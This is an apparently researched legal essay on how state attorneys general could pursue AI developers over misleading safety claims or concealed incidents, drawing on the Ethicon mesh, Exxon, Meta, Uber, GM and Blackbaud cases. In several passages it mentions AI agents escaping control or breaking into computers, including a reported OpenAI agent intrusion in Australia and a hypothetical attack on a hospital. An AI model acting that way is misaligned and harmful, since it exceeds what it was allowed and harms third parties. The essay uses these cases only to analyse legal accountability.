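Ethicon's main defence was that doctors already knew the risks. The courts agreed to judge the instructions from a doctor's point of view but found that doctors were still likely to be misled. Many had trained before the products existed, and some of the specialists who testified for Ethicon didn't know about complications the company had known about from the start. Ethicon had even told its sales staff that busy doctors struggled to keep up with new research. An AI developer therefore could not assume that a court would excuse a misleading system card because its readers were experts. Outside researchers may understand language models well and still have no way of knowing what happened in a company's private tests.

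Ethicon also complained that the trial judge had never discussed materiality. The appeal court found no case that settled whether California's attorney general must prove materiality when seeking civil penalties. It left the question open because the hidden risks were so obviously important to patients. The answer could matter more in a case about, say, how closely a developer monitors its internal tests.

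### How the court counted violations

California law sets a maximum penalty for each violation but does not define a violation. The trial judge counted every copy of a misleading leaflet, every visit to the product website and every sales conversation separately. The Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law carry separate penalties, so one leaflet could count twice. The judge counted 153,351 violations of the first law and 121,844 of the second, and set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum, for a total of $343,993,750.

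| Communication | Violations of both laws | Penalty | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions packed with devices | 66,343 | $82.9 million | Upheld |
| Printed marketing ordered by sales staff or by telephone | 76,697 | $95.9 million | Upheld |
| Website visits | 50,850 | $63.6 million | Upheld |
| Presentations to doctors | 111 | $0.1 million | Upheld |
| Other events and publicity materials | 47,629 | $59.5 million | Upheld |
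| Sales visits to doctors | 14,257 | $17.8 million | Struck out |
| Sponsored meals | 14,228 | $17.8 million | Struck out |
| Health fairs | 5,080 | $6.4 million | Struck out |

The appeal court removed the penalties for sales visits, meals and health fairs because the state hadn't proved what the sales staff said. The state had shown that Ethicon trained them to deliver a consistent message, but the state's accountant didn't know whether mesh had come up at any particular meal. The remaining penalties came to $302,037,500. An attorney general seeking penalties for what an AI company's sales staff told customers about safety would need recordings, transcripts or a script the staff followed.

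Ethicon wanted the court to count violations by days, or by patients who needed further surgery, instead of by communications. It relied on an older case about a newspaper advertisement, in which the court had refused to count every copy of the paper because the *Los Angeles Times* alone could have led to a penalty of over $2.5 billion under each law. The appeal court said that Ethicon had aimed its materials at doctors and likely patients, so each copy was a real opportunity to make a sale. A chatbot company's help page for parents is more like Ethicon's brochures than like a newspaper advertisement. It is less clear which of the two a general statement about safety on the company's home page resembles.

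The trial judge set the amount per violation after considering the severity of the injuries, the 17 years of misconduct, Ethicon's knowledge of the risks and Johnson & Johnson's net worth of $70.4 billion. The judge refused an injunction, partly because Ethicon had already corrected many of the statements and had agreed with other states to change its labels.

The California Supreme Court declined to review the case in July 2022, according to Johnson & Johnson's petition to the US Supreme Court (Johnson & Johnson, 2022). The US Supreme Court refused to hear it in February 2023, according to *California Attorney General's Victory in Mesh Case Becomes Final* (Lannon, 2023).

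### New York's loss to ExxonMobil

New York sued ExxonMobil under the Martin Act, the state's securities-fraud statute, over what the company told investors. The Act bans deception, concealment and false promises in selling or promoting securities such as shares. The attorney general has to prove that the company made a material false statement or misleading omission, but not that it meant to deceive anyone or that an investor relied on what it said. The state also sued under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which defines fraud in almost the same way.

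A fact is material under the Martin Act if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. An investor who reads a misleading sentence in one report may also have the annual accounts, other reports and press coverage, so the court has to judge how much difference the sentence made.

New York began investigating Exxon in 2015 and sued on 24 October 2018, according to Jenner & Block's *NY AG Strikes Out in Climate Fraud Suit Against Exxon* (2019). The state alleged that Exxon had used one set of numbers for the cost of future climate policies in public and another in private.

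The public number was a "proxy cost of carbon", which Exxon used to estimate how climate policies would reduce demand for oil and gas. In rich countries it approached $60 per ton of carbon dioxide by 2030 and $80 by 2040. Internally, Exxon estimated what a particular project's emissions might cost. These figures were generally lower, and planners could replace them with local ones. In Alberta, for example, they used the province's actual rules, which taxed only part of a project's emissions. New York argued that investors thought Exxon was applying the higher public figures to each project, and so believed it was better prepared for climate rules than it was.

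In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), Judge Barry Ostrager ruled for Exxon after a 12-day trial. He accepted that the two figures measured different things, which the state had conceded before any witness testified. Exxon had published two reports on climate risk in March 2014. In one of them, it said that its businesses included emissions costs in project plans "where appropriate" and that it did not publish the economic assumptions behind its investments.

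The state had even more trouble showing that any of this mattered to investors:

- It did not call a single investor who claimed to have been misled, although it had told the court that it would.
- Its one analyst, Rodger Reed of the bank Wells Fargo, read the reports about a year after publication and did not recall learning anything new from them.
- Exxon's share price did not rise the day after the reports came out. It did fall in January 2016 on news of a California investigation, but the judge reasoned that an investigation is bad news for a company whether or not it has lied.
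- The disputed costs were decades away and concerned projects that Exxon might never build. When a state expert put the higher figures into some of Exxon's internal models, the projects still made money.

New York had some evidence that Exxon's statements could mislead. In 2016 Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told shareholders that the company built a carbon price into "all of our economic models" for choosing investments. Reed, the analyst, wrote in a research note that Exxon applied a proxy cost to "all its future developments", and apparently thought the cost counted as a project expense. Justice Ostrager dealt with both in footnotes. He found that Tillerson's remark fitted the explanation given at trial and that any mistake Reed made should not have changed the analyst's view of the shares. The ruling is therefore more convincing on materiality than on the clarity of the statements,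 since a professional who followed the company seems to have misunderstood them in the way the state described.

Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York’s Climate-Change Accounting Case* reports that the state dropped two more fraud claims on the last day of trial, which alleged a scheme to mislead and investor reliance on Exxon's calculations. Attorney General Letitia James responded to the ruling by saying that Exxon had been "compelled to answer publicly", according to Insurance Journal's *Exxon Beats New York Claim of Climate Change Accounting Fraud* (2019). The decision does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

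### Safety statements in AI share offerings

The same law would apply if OpenAI or Anthropic misled investors in New York about safety while selling shares. The attorney general could also bring a case over statements outside the offering document. New York's case against Exxon was mainly about two reports on the company's website, so a case could also cover a safety framework or a chief executive's interview if the AI developer used it to promote its shares.

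By Ostrager's reasoning, "we consider safety before every release" would be too general to support a case, and a forecast of the dangers of AI in 2040 would be too speculative. But a statement that no model has ever escaped the company's control describes the past. If it were false, and the truth could drive away a major customer or delay the company's next model, New York would have a much better argument on materiality than it had against Exxon.

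Warnings about risk can also mislead. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled in *In re Alphabet* that investors could sue Google's parent company over reports that said its risks had not materially changed, although Google had already discovered a security flaw in its social network. By the same logic, an AI developer may mislead investors by warning that its models "could" act outside their limits if it knows that one already has.

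Materiality would be harder to prove in one respect, because a company selling shares to the public for the first time has no record of daily market prices. The state therefore could not test whether a false statement in the offering document had pushed the price up. It could look for a fall in the price when the truth came out, but it would also want a record of the questions investors asked before buying, and preferably an investor willing to testify. The same statement could also matter to one audience and not another, since parents might care a great deal about a weak parental control that has almost no effect on the company's value.

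### Differences between these cases and AI

Internal documents helped the states most when they dealt with exactly the same subject as the public statement. Ethicon described problems as "transitory" in published material, but its own doctor wrote that they were not. Exxon's private numbers differed from its public ones, but it could explain why. An AI developer might likewise have an alarming internal test result and a reassuring published one because it had tested two versions of a model, or the same version with and without safeguards. An attorney general would have to rule that out before calling the difference deception.

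The slow pace of the cases is a bigger problem. California and Ethicon agreed in October 2012 to pause the legal time limits during the state's investigation, and the judgment became final more than ten years later. New York lost to Exxon after about four years, and Massachusetts reached the tobacco settlement after about three. Ethicon's instructions stayed largely the same from launch until 2015, so the evidence was still relevant at trial. AI developers, however, often replace a model within a year. A court could still impose penalties for statements about an old model, but ordering the company to correct that model's system card would achieve little. An order about how the company tests and describes all its models would be more useful.

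The tobacco and mesh cases also had more evidence of harm than AI cases do now. Researchers had studied smokers for decades by the 1990s. In the mesh case, one of California's experts had examined about 500 pieces of mesh removed from patients. Claims about chatbots and self-harm may come to resemble those cases as evidence accumulates. Claims about catastrophic risk are closer to the Exxon case because they concern events that may never happen. An attorney general can avoid that difficulty by suing over a false account of a test instead of a forecast.

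Cigarette companies spent decades denying that their products were dangerous, whereas leading AI developers often warn the public about theirs. A developer could use those warnings to argue that nobody was deceived about the general danger. The warnings would be a much weaker defence if the developer had made a specific false statement, such as claiming to have fixed a fault it knew was still there.

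## State cases over Meta's child-safety claims

The closest precedent for a state case against an AI developer is the litigation against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. States accused Meta of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when its own researchers had found otherwise. A New Mexico jury agreed in March 2026, and in August Meta settled with almost every other state for up to about $18 billion.

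### What Meta said and what its researchers found

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles about internal Meta documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied before leaving. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that attorneys general from both parties then investigated the company, led by eight states. On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in a federal court in California, and nine other attorneys general sued in their own courts. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which 29 states and Meta filed at the end of the federal case, the states alleged that Meta had used its technology to "ensnare" young people, repeatedly misled the public about the dangers, and collected data on children under 13 in breach of federal privacy law.

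The disputed statements included Meta's quarterly estimates of how often people saw posts that broke its rules. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of bullying and harassment. In a survey Meta ran the same year, about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The states alleged that Meta publicised its reassuring estimates while withholding alarming survey results like these.

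Both kinds of number could be accurate. If bullying posts made up 0.05% of views, a teenager who looks at 2,000 posts a week would see one every week on average. As with Pieces Technologies' error rates, the figure depends heavily on the denominator. Meta divided by views, but a parent would probably want to know how many children had a bad experience.

Executives also reassured Congress. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that, according to research the company had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. That could be true but still misleading, because according to an internal slide from 2019, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. In September 2021 Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, rejected a senator's description of the company's products as addictive, although teenagers had told its researchers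 that they felt addicted to Instagram and couldn't stop.

The states also alleged that Zuckerberg overruled staff in 2020 when they proposed banning image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Outside experts had told the company that such filters could harm young users.

Most of this research relied on what teenagers said about themselves, which can't show that Instagram caused their problems. An experiment on Facebook users came closer to showing cause. In November 2025, lawyers for school districts suing Meta in the same federal court alleged that Meta had studied people who gave up Facebook for a week in 2020, and that the participants had reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and did not publish the results, and later said the method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, which could have affected their answers. But a company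 that considers a study too weak to publish still has to be careful about telling the public that it has seen no evidence of harm.

The leak started the investigation, but the states needed much more than the leaked documents to prepare for trial. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over after they sued.

### The federal court's ruling on deception

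Meta asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its reassurances were opinions or general aspirations rather than factual claims. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed parts of the states' unfairness claims under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. She let the deception claims continue, finding that state deception laws could cover the states' allegations that Meta spent years misleading the public about addiction and mental harm. She also let the states rely on Meta's alleged failure to warn users about dangers it knew of, as well as on its statements.

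At that stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that Meta had deceived anyone. The jury would have had to decide whether Meta's reassurances had misled people or were mere puffery.

The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting their cases first. The day before, the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) summed up the state's argument that Meta had designed a product that was dangerous for young users, knew about the danger and lied about it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying on 25 August and defended the company's record on child safety. The parties announced a settlement the next day, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and the jury never reached a verdict.

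### New Mexico's verdict

New Mexico sued separately in December 2023 and focused more on sexual exploitation. Investigators for its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had opened accounts in the names of fictional children and reported receiving sexual material and approaches from adults, so the state had its own evidence before it saw any of Meta's files. An attorney general's staff could test a public chatbot in the same way, but not a model that a developer uses only internally.

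The case went to trial in Santa Fe in February 2026. On 24 March the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by making false or misleading statements and by taking unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million.

The Act allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. One juror said afterwards that the jury had compromised on how many teenagers were affected and then applied the maximum penalty for each. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson, by contrast, the judge counted leaflets, website visits and presentations. Counting affected children is easier to explain to a jury, but it depends on an estimate, which the company can challenge on appeal. Meta said it would appeal.

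A judge sitting without a jury then considered the state's public nuisance claim. In August the judge ordered another $567 million in relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). New Mexico won the entire combined total of $942 million, though news reports sometimes present it as a win for the states in general. The jury's penalties for breaking consumer law make up only about 40% of that total.

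### The August 2026 settlement

Meta reached its main settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas announced a separate deal for more than $1 billion the same day, according to ABC13 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026). That largely explains why some reports give a total of $17 billion and others $18 billion. New Mexico did not join the settlement because it had already won at trial. *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement with States*, by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, reports that Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

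| Part of the total | Amount | When Meta has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main settlement, guaranteed | At least $12.1 billion | In yearly instalments |
| Main settlement, conditional | Up to $5 billion | Only if other platforms adopt similar limits |
| Texas | More than $1 billion | Under a separate agreement |

The split between guaranteed and conditional money comes from the District of Columbia's announcement, republished by a local news site as *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, the first guaranteed instalment was due by 26 September 2026 and the rest fall due each January from 2027, but no state receives money until a court has entered that state's judgment. California gets the largest share, about $154 million a year.

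These are huge sums for a consumer-protection case, but Meta can afford them. The full $17.1 billion, spread over roughly ten years, is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. New Mexico's $942 million award comes to about $440 per resident, whereas California will get at most about $56. An appeal could still reduce New Mexico's award.

Meta also has to change its products. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

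- a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications overnight or during school hours;
- no visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures;
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised;
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

Meta must also do more to detect users' ages and remove children under 13. The time limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined, with compulsory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) calls the limit a "hard cap", although parents, but not teenagers, can switch it off.

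If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform and lasts ten years instead of five, and Meta also owes the conditional money. Meta still published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to make the same commitments, and its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, repeated the request to Fortune (2026). Meta may think the extra cost is worthwhile because, without matching limits, a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can switch to TikTok.

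Two other terms are more relevant to safety claims. The first is an injunction that bars Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. State law already prohibited such statements, but under the injunction Meta would also be disobeying a court if it made them.

The second is an independent auditor, who will check for five years whether Meta has made the changes and whether they work. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor can examine Meta's data, systems and records, talk to its staff, and report to a committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public. Swift's *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers consider this a key term, and that New Mexico did not get a similar term in its court order.

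The auditor has no access to privileged material, which could become a serious gap if Meta routes sensitive research through its lawyers. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day the parties filed it, but at the hearing she raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Meta did not admit wrongdoing in the joint motion and maintained that its actions had been "reasonable and lawful at all times", but Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, welcomed what he called its decision to "accept responsibility". Meta accepted new obligations, but only the New Mexico jury has found, in these state cases, that it misled the public about child safety.

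### Meta's defence and its critics

Meta's best argument about the leaked research was that journalists had misread it. In September 2021 the company pointed out that some of the studies involved only about 40 teenagers, and that the finding about body image came only from girls who already felt bad about their bodies. On 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

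Those are fair points about whether Instagram harms the average teenager. They help less against a deception claim, because the states did not need to prove that Instagram was bad for most girls. If Meta knew of a serious problem for a substantial minority, parents would want to know. Meta could have published the full survey and explained how small the samples were. The company released two of the slide decks at the end of September 2021, after the Journal had reported on them.

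Meta also argued that it had added many protections for teenagers, and described the settlement as "building on our longstanding efforts". New features can make a product safer without changing whether the company's earlier claims about it were true.

Critics of the settlement objected that it left Meta's business largely intact. Katharina Kopp argued in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta will still have a reason to capture as much of young people's attention as it can, because it sells that attention to advertisers. EPIC wanted more action on how Meta uses personal data. Torrez told Fortune that the settlement was weaker than what New Mexico had obtained. Weiser disagreed, saying the states had got more than any court was likely to order. The law scholar Calvert observes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State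 Attorneys General* (2026) that both sides in a settlement give something up and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied.

The official summaries of the Meta settlement from California and Illinois do not mention any duty to publish internal research about harm to teenagers, even though the states had built much of their case on such research. The tobacco companies, by contrast, had to put their documents online. The public will learn from the auditor's summaries whether Meta's new features work, but Meta could discover a different problem next year and not disclose it, as long as it said nothing misleading.

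### From first warning to remedy

Meta's researchers described Instagram's effect on girls' body image in 2019, about seven years before the settlement. Zuckerberg rejected the proposed ban on cosmetic-surgery filters in 2020, and Meta agreed to one in 2026. Meta accepted the new limits almost five years after the Journal first published its findings, so someone who was 13 at the time of publication was 18 or nearly 18 by then.

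Nearly three of those years came after the states sued. The parties negotiated for more than two years but settled only in the second week of the trial, while the head of Instagram was testifying. New Mexico, which sued alone, won its verdict two years and three months after filing its complaint and got the judge's order about five months later, so it was only slightly faster than the coalition.

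### What carries over to AI developers

Like Meta, AI developers study the risks of their own products and repeatedly assure the public that they take those risks seriously. Those were the two facts about Meta that mattered most to the states. A developer's evidence may be clearer than Meta's, because Meta's researchers mostly had to ask teenagers how they felt, while an AI developer may have a log showing exactly what a model did during a test.

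AI developers also publish far more unflattering research than Meta did, often in system cards. An attorney general would find it harder to prove that a company hid a danger it had publicly described, unless the company left out the worst results. Companies may also respond to Meta's experience by doing less research, since the states would have had a much weaker case if Meta had never surveyed its users.

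The biggest difference is who gets hurt. Meta addressed its assurances to parents and teenagers, and the states alleged that those same groups suffered the consequences. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers could harm patients who have never used the product or read anything its developer published. An attorney general could still sue the developer for misleading its customers about how well it controlled the agent, but refunding those customers wouldn't help the hospital. To get a remedy for the hospital and its patients, the state would probably need an unfairness or public nuisance claim. The product changes would also have to be different, because Meta's time limits and parental controls work by changing how people use its apps, and the hospital isn't using the AI agent.

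## When concealing an incident is unlawful

A company that conceals an incident breaks the law only if it had a duty to disclose it, so an attorney general who suspects a cover-up has to identify that duty as well as uncover the incident. Attorneys general argued that Uber, General Motors and the software company Blackbaud had such a duty, and all three settled. The duty is harder to identify when an AI system breaks into a computer but apparently takes no personal data, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia in June 2026.

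### What counts as concealment

A company conceals an incident when it knows about it and keeps important facts from people it has a duty to tell. Critics often accuse companies of concealment when they have done something slightly different:

- The company didn't know. It can't conceal an incident it hasn't discovered, although it may have broken a promise to watch for one.
- It disclosed late. Missing a legal deadline is a violation even if nobody meant to hide anything.
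- It told only some people. A company can lawfully inform a regulator and not its customers, unless it owed the customers notice too or had told them something inconsistent.
- It minimised the incident. This is often the easiest conduct for an AG to challenge, because the company has made a statement that the AG can compare with the facts.

A delay becomes concealment if the company uses the time to hide evidence or mislead people who ask. Deliberate concealment can also lead to criminal charges.

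It can be unclear when a company "knows" about an incident. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so executives can't defend it by saying that nobody told them. AI developers raise a newer problem because their logs may contain a complete record of an incident for months before anyone reads it. It would be hard to argue that the company knew about the incident all that time, but an AG could reasonably ask why nobody had checked the logs.

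### Where a duty to speak comes from

A company's duty to disclose an incident most often comes from something it has already said, because silence about the incident can turn that statement into a half-truth. If its web page says that no model has ever left its test environment, the page misleads every new reader after a model gets out. Puffery such as "we take security seriously" creates much less of a duty.

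A company may also have to disclose a danger to its customers when it alone knows about the danger. Exclusive knowledge is one of the four circumstances the California courts considered in the pelvic mesh case, but it has limits. In *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012), a case about laptops that could overheat, a federal appeals court applied California law and required the customers to show that the company knew of the defect when it sold them the laptops. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), a customer argued that Mars should have stated on its chocolate labels that some of its cocoa came from suppliers who used child slave labour. The same court ruled that Mars had no duty to do so, because the labour practices did not affect how the chocolate worked as a product.

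The Mars ruling could help an AI developer whose agent attacks a stranger's computer, because the developer's customers still have a chatbot that works. An AG could answer that the incident revealed a flaw in the product, and that the same thing might happen on a customer's account. That answer is convincing if the developer sells the same model with the same safeguards, but weaker if the incident involved an internal model that no customer can use.

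Silence can also be unfair without being deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered a manufacturer that had known for years that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors and burn the driver. The Commission decided that the company's silence about the hazard was unfair because it caused serious injuries, but was not deceptive because it created no false impression. An AG could use the same reasoning against a developer that had made no relevant safety claims, but would need evidence of substantial harm to consumers.

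The third source of a duty to disclose is a statute that sets a reporting deadline. California's data breach law, the first in the country, took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. Massachusetts requires notice "as soon as practicable", while Florida allows 30 days. Federal rules give carmakers five working days to report a safety defect, and California and New York have recently set deadlines for reporting some AI incidents. Under these laws the state doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. But a company doesn't have to give notice if the incident falls outside the statute's definition, and most breach laws cover only particular kinds of personal information, such as a name combined with a Social Security or driver's licence number.

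### Uber and the 2016 breach

In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and found keys to the company's stored data. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (2018), the hackers took the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 57 million riders and drivers, and the licence numbers of 600,000 US drivers. Uber learned of the breach that November.

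The FTC was already investigating a similar breach from 2014, and Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had just testified to the agency about how the company encrypted its data. According to *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as "research" under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had just downloaded some unencrypted data.

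Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had not downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. Courthouse News reports that Uber's board carried out an internal review before the announcement in November 2017, a year after the company first learned of the breach.

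All 50 states and the District of Columbia settled with Uber for $148 million in September 2018, after using both breach-notification and consumer-protection laws against the company. The Alaska Attorney General (2018) said that Uber had broken both of that state's laws, the first by failing to tell drivers promptly about the breach. California accused Uber of failing to tell more than 174,000 drivers in that state, according to CBS News.

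The breach laws mainly protected the 600,000 drivers whose licence numbers the hackers took, although news coverage usually gives the figure of 57 million people. In most states, the theft of names and phone numbers alone would not have required a notice. The settlement works out at about $247 for each of those drivers, or $2.60 for each of the 57 million people. Most of the money went to the states, but Alaska paid $100 to each affected driver there.

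Uber also had to improve its passwords, protect data stored with other companies, and hire an outside assessor to check its security regularly. The term most relevant to concealment was a "corporate integrity program" through which employees could report ethical concerns about colleagues. The program included a misconduct hotline and annual training, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *AG Racine Reaches $148 Million Nationwide Settlement Over Uber Data Breach*. Several employees had known about the payment to the hackers, so a trusted way to report it might have exposed the breach sooner.

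Federal prosecutors charged Sullivan personally. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of hiding someone else's felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Two of his arguments on appeal are relevant to AI developers.

Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to decide whether he had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The appeals court disagreed because Uber had to answer the FTC's formal questions, as Sullivan conceded, and he could be convicted of wilfully causing the company to withhold information even if he had no duty of his own. An AI developer that has a second, similar incident while answering a regulator's questions about the first, and the executive who approves its answers, would be in much the same position as Uber and Sullivan.

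He also argued that the non-disclosure agreement had made the hackers' access lawful, but the court held that Uber could not authorise a break-in after it had happened. By analogy, an AI developer probably couldn't make its agent's intrusion lawful by getting the victim's permission later, though the Uber ruling concerned human hackers who had intended to break in. The court amended its opinion in November 2025 without changing the result, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

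### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors fitted some of its cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine would then cut out, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* sets out what the company knew:

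- Before production began in 2002, GM's tests showed that the switch moved too easily. The engineer in charge approved it anyway.
- In 2004 and 2005, employees, journalists and customers experienced sudden stalls. GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car.
- In June 2005, GM publicly acknowledged the problem but said it posed no safety concern.
- By spring 2012, staff investigating crashes had learned that the switch could disable the airbags, and they knew of several deaths that it might have contributed to. Some supervisors and company lawyers knew too.
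- In February 2014, GM finally told its federal regulator and the public, and began recalling cars.

GM took about 20 months to make a report that was due within five days. For roughly the first year, its dealers were still selling used cars with the switch, accompanied by certificates stating that the ignition systems met safety standards. Staff kept their investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, so they could work out how to present and handle the problem before announcing a recall. They also gave the regulator incomplete presentations about how promptly GM dealt with safety defects.

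A private lawsuit did much to expose the defect. The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, sued GM. The family's engineer compared the switch from Melton's car with a newer one and discovered that GM had changed the design without changing the part number. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, described this in a 2014 report. The regulator had received complaints about the cars for years without finding the cause.

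In September 2015, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the ignition switch defect and had misled consumers. It agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, whose job included reviewing its public statements about safety. GM had then acknowledged 15 deaths. By the time the states settled two years later, 124 deaths and 275 injuries had been linked to the defect, according to Insurance Journal's *GM to Pay States $120 Million to Settle Ignition Switch Claims* (2017). Much of the difference in the death counts came from a compensation fund that accepted claims on less proof than GM's engineers had required for their count.

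GM settled with the states for $120 million in October 2017. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Slatery Announces $120 Million Settlement with General Motors* (2017) lists every state except Arizona, which was suing separately. The states alleged under consumer-protection law that GM had continued to market its cars as safe and reliable after learning of the defect, and had delayed the recalls.

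The states also claimed that GM had known for much longer than it admitted. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Joins $120M Settlement with General Motors over Defective Ignition Switch* (2017), they alleged that some employees had realised as early as 2004 that the switch could stop airbags from inflating. In the federal account, engineers knew about the stalls in 2004 but decided that they weren't a safety problem. If the federal account is right, GM failed for most of the next eight years to understand a danger that it should have investigated properly, and concealed it only from 2012. The states could have argued that the 2005 assurance was deceptive on either account, because GM had little basis for it.

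Under the settlement, GM cannot call a vehicle safe unless it meets federal safety standards, and it must make its dealers complete recall repairs before they sell a used car as certified. Both terms apply to what GM tells buyers. GM said separately that it would keep a new safety organisation and a programme encouraging employees to speak up.

### Blackbaud's incomplete warning

Blackbaud sells software that charities, schools and healthcare organisations use to manage donor and other records. In May 2020 it discovered that criminals had broken into its systems, copied customers' data and demanded a ransom. It paid the ransom, and announced the attack in July. The breach affected more than 13,000 customers and millions of people whose details they held, according to The Record's *Blackbaud agrees to $49.5 million settlement with AGs*.

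In its July announcement, Blackbaud said the criminals had not obtained bank account details or Social Security numbers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, found in March 2023 that Blackbaud's technical and customer service staff had learned within days that this was wrong but did not tell the executives responsible for public statements. In August the company filed a quarterly report that described the theft of such data as something that might happen, and it did not publicly correct the record until the end of September. Blackbaud paid $3 million to settle with the SEC.

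Blackbaud announced this breach itself, and its customers relied on that announcement when they decided whether to warn their donors, patients and students. The states alleged that Blackbaud had played down the breach and led customers to believe that they didn't need to notify anyone, so some people learned of it late and others never did. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches settlement with Blackbaud for data breach* (2023) also accuses the company of refusing to tell customers what data the criminals had taken.

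Businesses that build products on an AI developer's model depend on the developer in a similar way. If the developer tells them that a security problem affected only a test version, they cannot independently check the claim and will probably repeat it to their own users.

In October 2023, 49 states and the District of Columbia settled with Blackbaud for $49.5 million. NonProfit PRO's *Blackbaud Reaches $50M Settlement With 49 States, District of Columbia* lists the laws involved: state laws on consumer protection, breach notification and the security of personal information, and the federal health privacy law. Blackbaud did not admit wrongdoing. It agreed to report security incidents to its chief executive and board, help customers meet their own notification duties, encrypt its databases, and pay for outside assessments for seven years. The requirement to inform the chief executive addressed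 the SEC's finding that nobody had told executives a company statement was wrong.

California did not join the multistate settlement with Blackbaud. Kelley Drye's *Blackbaud Settles Multistate Investigation Related to Data Breach for $49.5 Million* notes that the settlement let the participating states reopen discussions if another state won stricter terms within a year, and suggests that the parties had California in mind. California settled separately in June 2024 for $6.75 million, nearly twice the largest payment to any state in the earlier deal.

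### Whether notification laws reduce harm

Breach notices could reduce harm in two ways. People who receive one can watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit, and companies that want to avoid sending one may invest more in security. The best-known study of the combined effect, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), compared the identity thefts that people in each state reported to the FTC before and after the state adopted a notification law. States adopted their laws in different years between 2002 and 2009, which helped separate the effect of the laws from national trends. The study estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

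The effect is modest, and the measure is imperfect because many victims never complain to the FTC. A notice may also prompt people to discover and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) examined breaches and identity theft in the United States from 2005 to 2017 and also found only a slight reduction. It noted a further benefit to security researchers, who learn about more breaches when AGs publish the notices they receive.

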